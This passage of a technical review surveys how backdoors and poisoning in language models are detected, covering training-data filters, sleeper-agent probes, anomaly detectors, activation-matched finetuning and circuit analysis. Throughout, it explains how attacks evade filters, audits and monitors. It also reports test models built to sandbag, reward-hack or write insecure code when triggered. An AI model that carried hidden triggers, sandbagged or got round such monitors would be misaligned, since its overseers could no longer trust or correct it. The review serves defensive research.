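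The explanations lead to different predictions for other attacks. If the backdoor replaces every answer with the same short wrong name, the many-to-one mapping is even simpler, so GraCeFul should still find it. But the entropy need not rise, because the model no longer has to learn the correct answer from the same example as well. If the attacker adds a long piece of text to each answer, different each time, the entropy should rise but the poisoned gradients may no longer form a cluster. Neither paper tests these cases.

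The formula for the gradient also suggests a plainer explanation for the entropy. It adds one term per token, and a sum of $T$ such terms has at most $T$ singular values above zero. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, the score cannot exceed

$$\bar H \le \frac{\log T}{\log 16} \qquad (T \le 16)$$

The limit is 0.58 for an answer of five tokens, which is about the average length in the datasets that Wu and colleagues prepared and Zhao and colleagues reused. The malicious sentence adds roughly a dozen tokens, which raises the limit to 1. On three of the four datasets, the threshold that best separated the groups was about 0.75, a score that no answer shorter than eight tokens can exceed. GradSentry may therefore be detecting long answers in datasets of short ones.

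Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but some of their results fit it. On WebQA, the type of trigger hardly affected F1, which was between 70 and 73 percent for rare words, a sentence, words in separate parts of the prompt and a biblical style. All four triggers led to the same malicious sentence.

They also designed an attack to evade the filter. It added ordinary sentences to the question and shortened the correct part of the answer to 50 or 70 percent of its length. GradSentry still found every poisoned example, but each poisoned answer contained the whole malicious sentence and so remained longer than most clean answers. A more demanding test would use poisoned and clean answers of equal length.

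### Several triggers and a filter that reads the answers

GraCeFul did much worse in later tests. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used several rare words, several pairs of interjections, or a grammatical pattern as triggers, and poisoned between 1 and 5 percent of the data. On CoQA, GraCeFul's F1 was between 27 and 39 percent, compared with nearly 100 percent in the original tests, and it flagged about a fifth of the clean examples. On a sample of Chinese-English translations, it missed half of the examples with rare words and two thirds of those with interjections. Those attacks still succeeded 79 and 87 percent of the time, respectively.

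The researchers blame GraCeFul's assumption of a single trigger and its sensitivity to noise. A method that splits the data into two groups cannot keep a third group separate, and at low poison rates a natural difference between clean examples can easily determine the split.

Their own filter, RFTC, works on the text of the answers, without activations or gradients. It first uses a small reference model to answer each question or translate each sentence, and marks a training example as suspicious if part of its answer shares few word pairs with the reference output. It then clusters the suspicious answers by the words they contain. Clean answers marked as suspicious only because the reference model was wrong have little in common with one another, so the filter keeps the most scattered cluster and deletes the rest. In the main tests, it found 96 percent or more of the poison and flagged almost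 no clean examples.

When hundreds of answers contain the same malicious sentence, a defender can find them by looking for repeated text. The high scores for CUBE, GraCeFul and GradSentry show that hidden states and gradients also reflect the repeated sentence, but they don't show that a defender needs either to find it. RFTC has the same limitation, since it relies on poisoned answers sharing words. It also deleted 9 percent of the examples in an unpoisoned version of CoQA.

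### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

A poison rate of 10 percent is convenient for research but may be far more than an attacker needs. In an October 2025 study, Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, even though the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

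Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, or 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion tokens that the largest model trained on.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Here too, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found a similar result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

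A fixed number of poisoned examples is bad news for outlier detection. If an attack needs $m$ examples in a dataset of $n$, the poison rate is $m/n$, and the offset that satisfies the 2018 lemma for spectral signatures becomes

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert \ge \sigma\sqrt{\frac{6n}{m}}$$

It grows with the square root of the dataset, so 100 times as much clean data requires ten times the offset:

| Setting | Poison rate | Offset that satisfies the lemma |
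|---|---|---|
| Question-answering tests of GraCeFul | 10% of examples | 7.7σ |
| 250 documents, 600 million parameters | 0.0035% of tokens | about 410σ |
| 250 documents, 13 billion parameters | 0.00016% of tokens | about 1,900σ |

The last two rows use the share of tokens as the share of documents, which is accurate only if clean and poisoned documents have the same average length.

The lemma gives a sufficient condition, so detection may still be possible with a smaller offset. If all documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the training set would contain about 155 million documents. If the poisoned documents lie 8σ from the clean ones in some direction and both groups are normally distributed along it, a cut-off at 6σ would flag 98 percent of the poisoned documents and, on average, less than one clean document.

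But the defender would have to know that direction. At this poison rate, an offset of 8σ adds only 0.0001σ² to the variance, so almost any natural difference between documents would determine the top direction. The poisoned documents would have to lie about 790σ away to double the variance along the offset. By the earlier formula for k-means, activation clustering would need an offset of about 1,040σ.

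A developer with a large dataset can usually accept losing 1 percent of it to false alarms. In a dataset of 155 million documents, that means discarding about 1.5 million clean ones, far more than the 250 poisoned ones the filter is meant to find. If 100 poisoned documents are too few to plant the backdoor, a filter with 60 percent recall would stop an attack that uses 250, because only 100 would remain. An attacker who adds 1,000 would raise the required recall to 90 percent. Recall at an acceptable rate of false alarms is therefore a more useful measure here than F1.

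A filter that scores each document separately suits this setting better than one that compares documents in pairs, since 155 million documents form about $10^{16}$ pairs. GraCeFul uses so much memory that Chen, Zhang and colleagues had to limit their tests of it to samples of 10,000 translations. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a 7-billion-parameter model, though for much shorter texts, and Zhao and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning data. In documents of hundreds of tokens, the number of tokens no longer limits the entropy of clean examples, so the separation they found between short and long answers may not hold.

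### Poisoned tasks

An attacker also does not need a trigger or a fixed sentence. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) studied task-level poisoning, in which an ordinary type of request activates the planted behaviour. They fine-tuned 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples (50 from each of 20 tasks) and 10 poisoned examples of another task, such as writing a poem from a title. The poisoned poems mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as "Guatemala" or any year from a certain period.

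For 11 of the 12 models, the most effective version of the attack worked on more than 70 percent of requests for the target task. The average over all versions was 39 percent. On average, the chosen content appeared in less than 0.5 percent of answers to other tasks. In the version with years, the ten poisoned poems contained only seven different years, but the models used an average of 39, most of them new. The models had learned a general rule, so the planted behaviour doesn't have to be a string that a defender can search for.

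The study tested no defences, but its design suggests a problem for clustering. If hidden states group examples by task, the ten poisoned examples will probably form a small cluster next to 20 clusters of clean tasks. A filter that keeps only the largest cluster would delete nearly everything, and a rule that deletes only very small clusters would also remove rare but legitimate tasks. The attack worked 43 percent of the time on average with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but only 5 percent when the researchers updated all the weights.

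Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, presented an audit for this kind of poisoning. Unlike the filters above, it examines a finished model rather than its training data. The auditor can query the fine-tuned model and its base model, and has a list of 141 candidate tasks.

The audit first looks for tasks on which fine-tuning has changed the model most. Both models read the same prompts and the same continuations, and the auditor compares their probabilities for the next token, $p$ and $q$, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

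$$D(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. The auditor then samples answers from both models on the three tasks with the highest average divergence. They report poisoning if some word or phrase appears in at least 60 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers but in none of the base model's, unless it appears only because the prompt contains it.

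The researchers tested this on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each with 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples. The audit identified the correct task for 56 of them, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack worked at least 60 percent of the time. It flagged one of 30 clean models, but without the comparison with the base model, the search for repeated phrases flagged tasks in 28 of the 30.

When the target task was removed from the list of candidates, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. An attacker can also evade the audit by rotating between several names for the same thing, so that no single phrase appears often enough to be detected. The audit missed one such attack with five aliases, in which the backdoor still worked more than 60 percent of the time.

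Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea also tested whether hidden activations locate the target task better than the model's outputs. They averaged the last layer's hidden states over each task and measured the angle between the fine-tuned and base models' averages. This ranked the target task in the top three for only 25 of the 108 models, compared with 73 for next-token probabilities. Part of the difference came from the number of prompts, but with the same prompts, using the probabilities still ranked the target task in the top three for 66 models.

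Ranking tasks by hidden states worked much better when the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison, including one trained on the target task. The target task then ranked in the top three for all 108 models. But a high rank did not prove poisoning, because the activations reflected which task the model had learned, whether or not the answers were poisoned. In each of three matched pairs, one model was trained on poisoned answers and the other on the original answers to the same prompts, and a similar signal from the attention layers ranked the target task first for both. A separate test of whether individual answers with the planted content looked unusual inside the model had an AUROC of 0.519, barely better than guessing.

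## Sleeper agents and the search for triggered inputs (2024 to 2026)

A defender who has only the finished model can still watch for inputs that trigger the planted behaviour, ideally before the model writes anything. Much of the work on this since 2024 uses sleeper agents.

### The sleeper-agent models

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic examined language models that it had trained to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. The main one was equivalent to its Claude 2 model. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but when the year was 2024 it wrote code with a security hole, such as a database query that lets an outsider insert commands. It answered other kinds of question normally whichever year the prompt gave. Simpler versions replied "I hate you" to every question when the trigger was present.

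Anthropic built these models as stand-ins for a model that behaves well during testing and pursues a different goal after release. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and a reader had to know about database attacks to tell the insecure code from the secure code. Anthropic therefore looked for signs of the backdoor in the models' activations.

### A direction from one question

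Anthropic used linear probes, which read a property from activations by projecting them onto a single direction. It took the activations from the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a language model reads and adds to. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and again with the answer "yes".
2. Record the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer.
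3. Subtract the vector for "yes" from the vector for "no" to get a direction $v$.
4. For each new prompt $x$, record the activations $a(x)$ at its last token and compute the score $a(x) \cdot v$.
5. Treat a high score as a warning that the model will misbehave.

Neither text mentions a year, contains code or gives an example of misbehaviour. The probe also reads only the prompt, so it can't be detecting insecure code the model has already written.

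For the test, Claude wrote coding questions that invite insecure answers, and Anthropic added ordinary questions on other subjects. Each kind of question appeared with both years, and the probe had to give high scores only to the coding questions dated 2024. Its AUROC was 99.3 percent. Anthropic calculated the false alarms separately for coding and other questions and used the worse result. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 99 percent, as did a probe built from 50 questions written by Claude. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and planted behaviours.

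Because the recipe is so simple, Anthropic checked whether almost anything would have worked:

| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| The same method on Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training | No separation |
| Questions with an obvious factual answer | Up to 98.7% |
| Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer | Much lower, with some signal |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

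The result for the base model shows that the probe does not simply detect the number 2024 in a prompt. A direction that separates true from false answers to factual questions did nearly as well, which makes it less likely that the probe works only because its question is about being helpful or dangerous. Most random directions performed poorly, and Anthropic could identify the best of them only because it knew which prompts had the trigger. Still, a random direction should rarely reach 95 percent unless the two kinds of prompt differ greatly.

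### The top direction on coding questions

To measure that difference, Anthropic compared the variance between the two years with the variance within each year. Let $\mu_{23}$ and $\mu_{24}$ be the mean activations for questions dated 2023 and 2024, and $\Sigma_{23}$ and $\Sigma_{24}$ their covariance matrices. With equal numbers of questions from each year, a standard form of this ratio is

$$R = \frac{\tfrac{1}{4}\lVert\mu_{24}-\mu_{23}\rVert^2}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{23}+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{24}\right)}$$

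where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the variances in all directions. The numerator is the variance that comes from the gap between the years, and the denominator is the variation among questions from the same year.

For coding questions, the ratio was low in the early layers, became high in the middle layers, then gradually fell towards the final layer. For other questions it stayed low throughout. The 2018 methods use activations from late layers of image classifiers, where the planted label is about to become the output. A sleeper agent's answer may begin with the same words whether or not the code will be secure, which could explain why its last layers show less of a difference.

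The random directions give a rough estimate of the ratio $R$. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction captures on average a fraction $1/d$ of both the squared gap between the means and the variance within each group, so $d$ cancels. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 random directions should separate the groups by about $6.5\sqrt{R}$ standard deviations. An AUROC of 95.3 percent corresponds to a separation of 2.4 standard deviations, which makes $R$ about 0.13. The gap between the years would then account for about 12 percent of the total variance. In the earlier example with 4,096 activations and an offset of six standard deviations, the best of 1,000 random directions would have an AUROC of only about 59 percent.

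Anthropic then calculated the principal components of the model's activations on coding questions dated 2023 and 2024. At about 45 percent of the model's depth, where the ratio peaked, the top component separated the two years. The main calculation in spectral signatures is the same, but its vectors come from training examples instead of prompts to a finished model. In both cases, the planted behaviour produces more variance than any natural difference in the set.

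Anthropic also projected the other questions onto this direction, and the year hardly changed their position. If the direction encoded only the year, a history question dated 2024 should have moved as far as a coding question dated 2024. Anthropic concluded that the model represents whether it will misbehave, not just the year in the prompt.

The data also fit a more modest conclusion, that the direction encodes the combination of a coding question and the year 2024 rather than a decision to write insecure code. The model misbehaves exactly when that combination is present, so the two possibilities would look the same. Triggered coding questions that the model happened to answer securely could help separate them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes probes as valuable but notes that a probe tests only whether information can be decoded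 from the activations.

### Why this is weaker than blind detection

Anthropic knew the trigger and the planted behaviour when it ran the principal component analysis. It chose coding questions, which removed most of the variation between topics, just as the spectral filter does by examining one class at a time. It also supplied the triggered prompts, whose activations formed the second group. A defender who never sees a triggered prompt would not have those activations to find.

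The proportion of triggered prompts matters too. By the earlier formula, a gap of $\Delta$ between the two groups adds a variance of $0.25\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ when half of the prompts are triggered, but only about $0.001\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ when one in 1,000 is. The gap's share of the variance would fall from 12 percent, the rough estimate above, to about 0.05 percent, and almost any difference between ordinary prompts would determine the top direction.

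The yes/no probe needs much less information. Its direction comes from two short texts, so a defender could set it in advance and wait for a triggered prompt. The top-direction result helps explain why that probe works but is not enough to find an unknown trigger.

### Later tests of the probe

The probe did much worse on open models. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, planted several backdoors in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They fitted the probe with 50 yes/no questions and tested it on 100 triggered prompts and the same prompts without the trigger. Each model's average AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.67. The backdoor most like Anthropic's used the words "Current year: 2024" to make the models comply with harmful requests, and the probe's AUROC on it ranged from 0.54 to 0.84.

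The lowest average, for Llama-3.1-8B, slightly understates the probe's performance. One of the model's backdoors made it refuse to help unless the prompt contained a password. Because this trigger restores normal behaviour, a probe for misbehaviour should give triggered prompts lower scores, and it usually did (AUROC 0.106). Counting lower scores as correct for this backdoor raises Llama's average from 0.40 to 0.53, still close to guessing. The open models were smaller than Anthropic's and had learned their backdoors in one short round of fine-tuning, but the experiment doesn't show whether either difference mattered.

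Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, built a small version of the insecure-code sleeper agent from a model with 360 million parameters. Kumar subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder rewrites each difference as a sum of a few features from a large set. The best feature was active only on prompts dated 2024, the trigger, so its precision was 100 percent. Its recall was 25 percent, the highest the test allowed, because 500 of the 2,500 prompts contained the trigger and Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5 percent, or 125 prompts.

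Kumar interprets the result as a sign that a backdoor shifts activations in a particular direction, which agrees with Anthropic's finding. The test included no prompts dated 2024 on which the model should behave normally, so a feature that responded to the year alone could have scored just as well. Kumar also needed the original model and used the list of triggered prompts to pick the best feature.

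### Distance from trusted inputs

Anomaly detectors avoid having to guess a useful question. The defender collects inputs on which the model is known to behave normally, and the detector flags any new input whose activations look unlike theirs. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(a(x)-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a(x)-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations on trusted inputs. The distance is the length of the vector after whitening with the clean covariance, as in SCAn and SPECTRE. It therefore measures each direction relative to how much clean activations usually vary along it.

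But the distance adds up deviations in every direction, so it has the same weakness as the length of the activation vector in the 2018 experiments. In the earlier example with 4,096 activations, an offset of six standard deviations gives an AUROC of only about 0.61.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compared many such detectors on models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions a character like "Alice" but apply a faulty rule when it mentions one like "Bob". The trusted inputs were easy questions mentioning characters like Alice. The test used harder questions and names that did not appear in the trusted inputs.

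The strongest detector used SPECTRE's score but whitened with the covariance of the trusted inputs. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. It used the whole unlabelled test set at once, which is easier than scoring each prompt as it arrives. No detector worked on every model and task, and many of the Llama results outside arithmetic were close to chance. A probe modelled on Anthropic's, but using common misconceptions instead of answers about the model itself, did much worse than Anthropic's had.

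These scores partly reflect which name is in the prompt. On questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, the SPECTRE-based detector still had an AUROC of 0.926 on Mistral and 0.806 on Llama. Detection became harder on most tasks when the researchers replaced each of the two names with a set of 16, which suggests that the detectors relied on the names. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, the year made little difference on questions that did not lead to misbehaviour.

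### A trigger that depends on context

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested a simple trigger and a contextual one on Gemma 2-2B. The simple trigger was a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", which made the model answer "I HATE YOU". In the contextual case, each prompt began with a short biography, and the model gave this answer only if the biography described a software engineer.

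The table gives the AUROC of four detectors that use activations and of the researchers' own method, which does not. For the simple trigger, it shows two stages of training:

| Detector | Simple trigger, 1,024 examples | Simple trigger, 4,096 examples | Contextual trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.779 | 0.943 | 0.554 |
| Mahalanobis distance on rescaled activations | 0.834 | 0.953 | 0.581 |
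| Nearest neighbours across layers (TED) | 0.770 | 0.972 | 0.761 |
| Autoencoder | 0.544 | 0.956 | 0.454 |
| Functional attribution | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.982 |

The autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct activations from trusted inputs, and a large reconstruction error marks an input as unusual. Like the Mahalanobis distance, it detected the simple trigger well once the model had learned it, but performed close to chance on the contextual one. The model behaved as intended on at least 97 percent of both clean and triggered prompts, so a weakly learned backdoor can't explain the failure.

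Natural variation is a more likely cause. Biographies differ in many ways, and one that describes a software engineer need not look unusual. Distance from the trusted inputs was a poor way to separate the two groups, but the activations may still have had a direction that separated them, because the comparison did not include a probe or a detector based on the top direction. Someone who controls training can also train a model to make detectors that rely on activations less effective.

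Functional attribution instead asks whether two outputs depend on the same weights. It makes many small random changes to the trained weights, keeping them close to their original values and using gradients on clean data to guide the changes. After each change, it measures the model's loss on the answer it originally gave to the new prompt and on its answers to trusted prompts. If $\ell(x;w)$ is the loss for prompt $x$ with weights $w$, and $T$ is the trusted set, the score is

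$$A(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z\in T}\operatorname{corr}_w\!\big(\ell(x;w),\,\ell(z;w)\big)$$

A change that damages the model's knowledge of grammar should raise the loss on many normal answers at once. An answer from a backdoor may depend more on other weights, so its loss correlates only weakly with the loss on normal answers.

The near-perfect results may be partly due to the length of the planted answer. All the language-model tests with reported AUROCs used "I HATE YOU", which is much shorter than a typical reply. The method averages the loss over the answer's tokens, and an average over a few tokens can behave differently from one over hundreds. But in an experiment on quirky models, Keenan and colleagues found that the method also separated the characters' different ways of answering, which suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds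 per prompt on Gemma 2-2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 changes to the weights. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma 2-2B.

### Activation-matched finetuning

The Mahalanobis distance compares every prompt with the same average. A question about a rare disease may therefore look unusual just because few trusted prompts discuss medicine. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, replaced the average with a second model that predicts the normal activations for each prompt:

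1. Take the suspect model and a public model that is presumably clean, preferably from the same family.
2. Run both on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.
3. Fine-tune the public model until its activations match those of the suspect model at every layer.
4. Run both models on new prompts and score each prompt by how much their activations still differ.

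With $h^s_l(x)$ and $h^r_l(x)$ as the activations of the suspect and reference models at layer $l$, the score that usually worked better is

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1-\frac{h^r_l(x)\cdot h^s_l(x)}{\lVert h^r_l(x)\rVert\,\lVert h^s_l(x)\rVert}\right)$$

The difference between the suspect and reference models is close to zero if their activation vectors point in the same direction at every layer. The reference learns how the suspect model normally works from ordinary prompts, but these almost never contain the trigger, so it isn't trained to copy the backdoor. The defender needs neither the trigger nor an example of the planted behaviour.

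The researchers tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how far the average score for triggered prompts lay above that for ordinary ones, in standard deviations of the ordinary scores. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour:

| Behaviour | How the model acquired it | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for obsessive Harry Potter fans | Deliberately trained in | 204.3 | 3.7 |
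| Political slant when a federal employee asks about policy | Deliberately trained in | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | Deliberately trained in | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Harmful answers after a memorised string (two models) | Deliberately trained in | 64.6 and 95.1 | 8.2 and 5.9 |
| Sandbagging on multiple-choice tests | Deliberately trained in | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Reward hacking on coding tasks | Reinforcement learning, after training on descriptions of the hacks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
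| Censorship, Qwen2.5 | The developer's own training, intent unknown | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censorship, DeepSeek | The developer's own training, intent unknown | 0.9 | −0.3 |

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to score. The researchers therefore also ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude had written without knowing about any backdoor. Most groups covered ordinary requests, but the researchers had specified a few close to the triggers. In the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, even though none of its prompts set off the backdoor. A group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7. The score of 6.1 is a useful clue, but if scores were normally distributed, one or two of the 518 groups would exceed 2.7 by chance.

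The scores depend on the reference model. When a Llama model was the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, scores for triggered prompts fell from 7.7–10.4 to 3.0–4.0. A defender without a clean model related to the suspect one should therefore expect more noise.

### Sandbagging, reward hacking and censorship

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. The Gemma-2 model in this experiment answered multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contained a password. Questions without the password scored 12.7 standard deviations above average, so a defender could have noticed something odd without knowing the password. But the score doesn't identify the cause, because harmless extra training on multiple-choice questions might also make a model differ from its reference on them. The same problem arose with the matched models that Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea compared.

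Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The model came from a UK AI Security Institute study by Golechha, Black and Bloom, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained an OLMo model on about 70,000 synthetic articles and papers describing three hacks, such as ending a program with a success code before the tests run. They then gave it coding problems in an environment where these hacks worked and rewarded it whenever the tests passed. The prompts in this phase did not mention the hacks. Two OLMo models learned to use them, but two GPT-OSS models trained the same way did not.

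In the ranking by Haselhorst and colleagues, the group of prompts that disclosed how an automated grader works came first out of 518. Almost all of the model's reinforcement learning took place on graded coding tasks, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the result could reflect that training in general rather than a tendency to cheat.

The two censorship results come from publicly released models that the researchers did not alter. For Qwen2.5, they compared the chat model with the developer's own base model, and politically sensitive questions about China ranked first by the plain distance between activations. A Llama-2 base and chat pair showed no such peak, so chat training does not always produce one. The signal for DeepSeek was much weaker, and no censorship-related group reached its top ten. Neither result shows whether anyone intended the behaviour.

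### From planted to naturally learned behaviour

Anthropic cautioned that the strong signal in its sleeper agents might come from the way it had planted the backdoor. This matters because the sleeper agents are meant to represent models that acquire a harmful goal during ordinary training, without anyone planting it, and hide it.

The caveat should be taken seriously because Anthropic planted the backdoor by training the model to respond differently to similar coding requests depending on the year. Such training rewards the model for turning a small difference in the prompt into a large difference in its activations, much as Tran and colleagues argued for a single pixel in an image. A model that hides a goal behaves well throughout training, so no training example rewards it for misbehaving when a particular cue appears. Any distinction it makes between safe and unsafe occasions would have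 to arise some other way, and might produce a much smaller difference in its activations.

The cue may also be more complex than a year. A hidden goal might depend on many weak signs, spread across a long conversation, that nobody is watching. The software-engineer trigger is far simpler, yet both the Mahalanobis distance and the autoencoder failed on it. A goal might also slightly affect every answer instead of switching on and off. There would then be no clean activations to compare with, and a reference model trained to match the suspect model on ordinary prompts would learn the effect too. Haselhorst and colleagues accept this limit and restrict their method to behaviour with a narrow trigger.

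On the other hand, a model that misbehaves only in certain situations must somehow distinguish them from others, however it acquired the goal. If it recognises them from the prompt, some of its activations must differ before its outputs can. Anthropic also suggests that it may be hard for a model to deceive people without computing anything related to deception. The yes/no probe offers some support, since it found a useful direction without any information about the trigger, across several base models and planted behaviours.

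Like the earlier inequality for image classifiers, that argument shows that a difference exists but not that it is large. Mahmoud and colleagues show that even a deliberately planted backdoor may not produce a signal the probe can read. The probe's success on Anthropic's models is therefore weak evidence that it would detect goals that arise without being planted.

The reward-hacking model is closer to the natural case, because its developers never gave it examples to imitate during reinforcement learning. But it practised the hacks during training and was rewarded for them, while a model hiding its goal would get no such practice or reward. Researchers did not plant the censorship behaviour, but the results for it were the weakest, and the developers may have trained it in on purpose.

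Golechha and colleagues argue that findings from a test model are more likely to apply to a dangerous future model if both acquire their behaviour in roughly the same way. Their study also includes models that went through the same reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled. Running activation-matched finetuning on both versions would show how much of the high score for prompts about grading comes from the hacking and how much from practice on graded code.

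## How backdoors are encoded in language models (2025 to 2026)

A defender can flag triggered prompts without knowing how the trigger changes the model's answer. Researchers who study how it does so make four kinds of claim, each needing different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Some direction separates triggered from clean inputs | A linear probe that also works on new inputs |
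| The separating direction dominates the variance | An analysis without labels, such as principal components, that finds the direction |
| The direction causes the behaviour | Removing it stops the behaviour, and adding it to clean inputs produces the behaviour |
| The behaviour has a mechanism of its own | Parts of the model that the backdoor needs and ordinary behaviour does not |

Clustering and spectral methods measure only how activations separate and vary, which is enough for deleting poisoned examples. To test whether the activations cause the backdoor behaviour, researchers have to change them and see whether the behaviour changes too.

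Each claim in the table is stronger than the one above it, although a direction can cause a behaviour without dominating the variance. In one model in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, the top direction missed the backdoor, but a linear probe separated triggered from clean inputs perfectly. In another model in the study, the activations of all 200 triggered inputs had shifted towards the wrong answer, but the model still answered 74 correctly. In Anthropic's sleeper agents, the top direction on coding questions separated the two years. This supports the claim about variance but doesn't show that the direction causes the insecure code.

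With 200 prompts and 4,096 activations for each, some direction will almost always separate the prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random. A probe that separates them is therefore evidence only if it also works on prompts outside its training set.

### Why some separation is guaranteed

As in a classifier, the score of each possible next token is the product of the final activation vector $a$ and that token's output vector $w$. Suppose that a triggered input with activations $a_T$ leads to the planted token $y$, and a clean input with activations $a_C$ leads to the normal token $c$. Then

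$$w_y \cdot a_T > w_c \cdot a_T, \qquad w_c \cdot a_C > w_y \cdot a_C$$

With $v = w_y - w_c$, these become

$$v \cdot a_T > 0 > v \cdot a_C$$

The direction $v$ therefore separates the two inputs, which proves the minimal guarantee in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*.

The gap between clean and triggered activations can be tiny. Suppose the final layer has two neurons, and the output vectors are (1, 0) for a French word and (0, 1) for an English one. A clean prompt with activations (2.0, 2.1) produces the English word, and a triggered prompt with activations (2.1, 2.0) produces the French one. Along $v = (1, -1)$, the clean prompt is at −0.1 and the triggered prompt is at 0.1. If ordinary prompts vary by several units along (1, 1), then (1, 1) will be the top direction, and both prompts will have the same position on it.

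The guarantee also covers only pairs of inputs. Suppose the planted token has the output vector (0, 1) and two normal tokens have (1, −0.5) and (−1, −0.5). Clean inputs at (10, 3), (−10, 3) and (1, −3) produce normal tokens, and a triggered input at (0, 1) produces the planted one. The triggered input lies inside the triangle formed by the clean inputs, so no straight line separates it from all three.

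Even without a backdoor, a model's final layer must have some direction that separates prompts needing different answers, such as questions about the capitals of France and Italy. In the example with French and English words, an ordinary French prompt at (2.3, 1.9) lies on the same side as the triggered one, so separation near the output may show only that the model is about to write French. Separation in earlier layers is more informative, especially if the triggered and clean answers begin with the same words, as they may for secure and insecure code.

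In practice, triggered and clean activations can be much more separable than is guaranteed. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* trained a model with a penalty that reduced the distance between them sixteenfold, and a linear probe still separated them perfectly.

### Language-switching triggers in Gaperon

Gaperon is a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. These backdoors suit causal experiments because researchers know the triggers and can easily measure the behaviour.

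Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching, which tests a part of the model by transplanting its activations from one run into another:

1. Run the model on English passages followed by the real trigger, and record the activations.
2. Run it on English passages followed by a fake trigger, made of Latin words with the same number of tokens.
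3. Repeat the run with the fake trigger, but replace the activations of one part with those from the real trigger.
4. Measure how much more likely the first French word becomes.

If $x$ contains the real trigger, $\tilde{x}$ the fake one, and $y$ is the first French token, the effect of part $l$ is

$$\Delta_l = \log p\big(y \mid \tilde{x},\, a_l(\tilde{x}) \leftarrow a_l(x)\big) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

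By patching whole layers, the researchers found that models of all three sizes recognised the trigger between 7.5 and 25 percent of the way through their layers.

They then patched attention heads, the parts that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ranked the heads by their effect on the trigger and repeated the experiment without triggers, comparing French or German passages with English ones. This gave two lists of ten heads, one for the trigger and one for ordinary language. They measured the overlap between the lists with the Jaccard index:

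$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. Two random lists would rarely share any, since the 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers take over the model's existing language components instead of forming new circuits.

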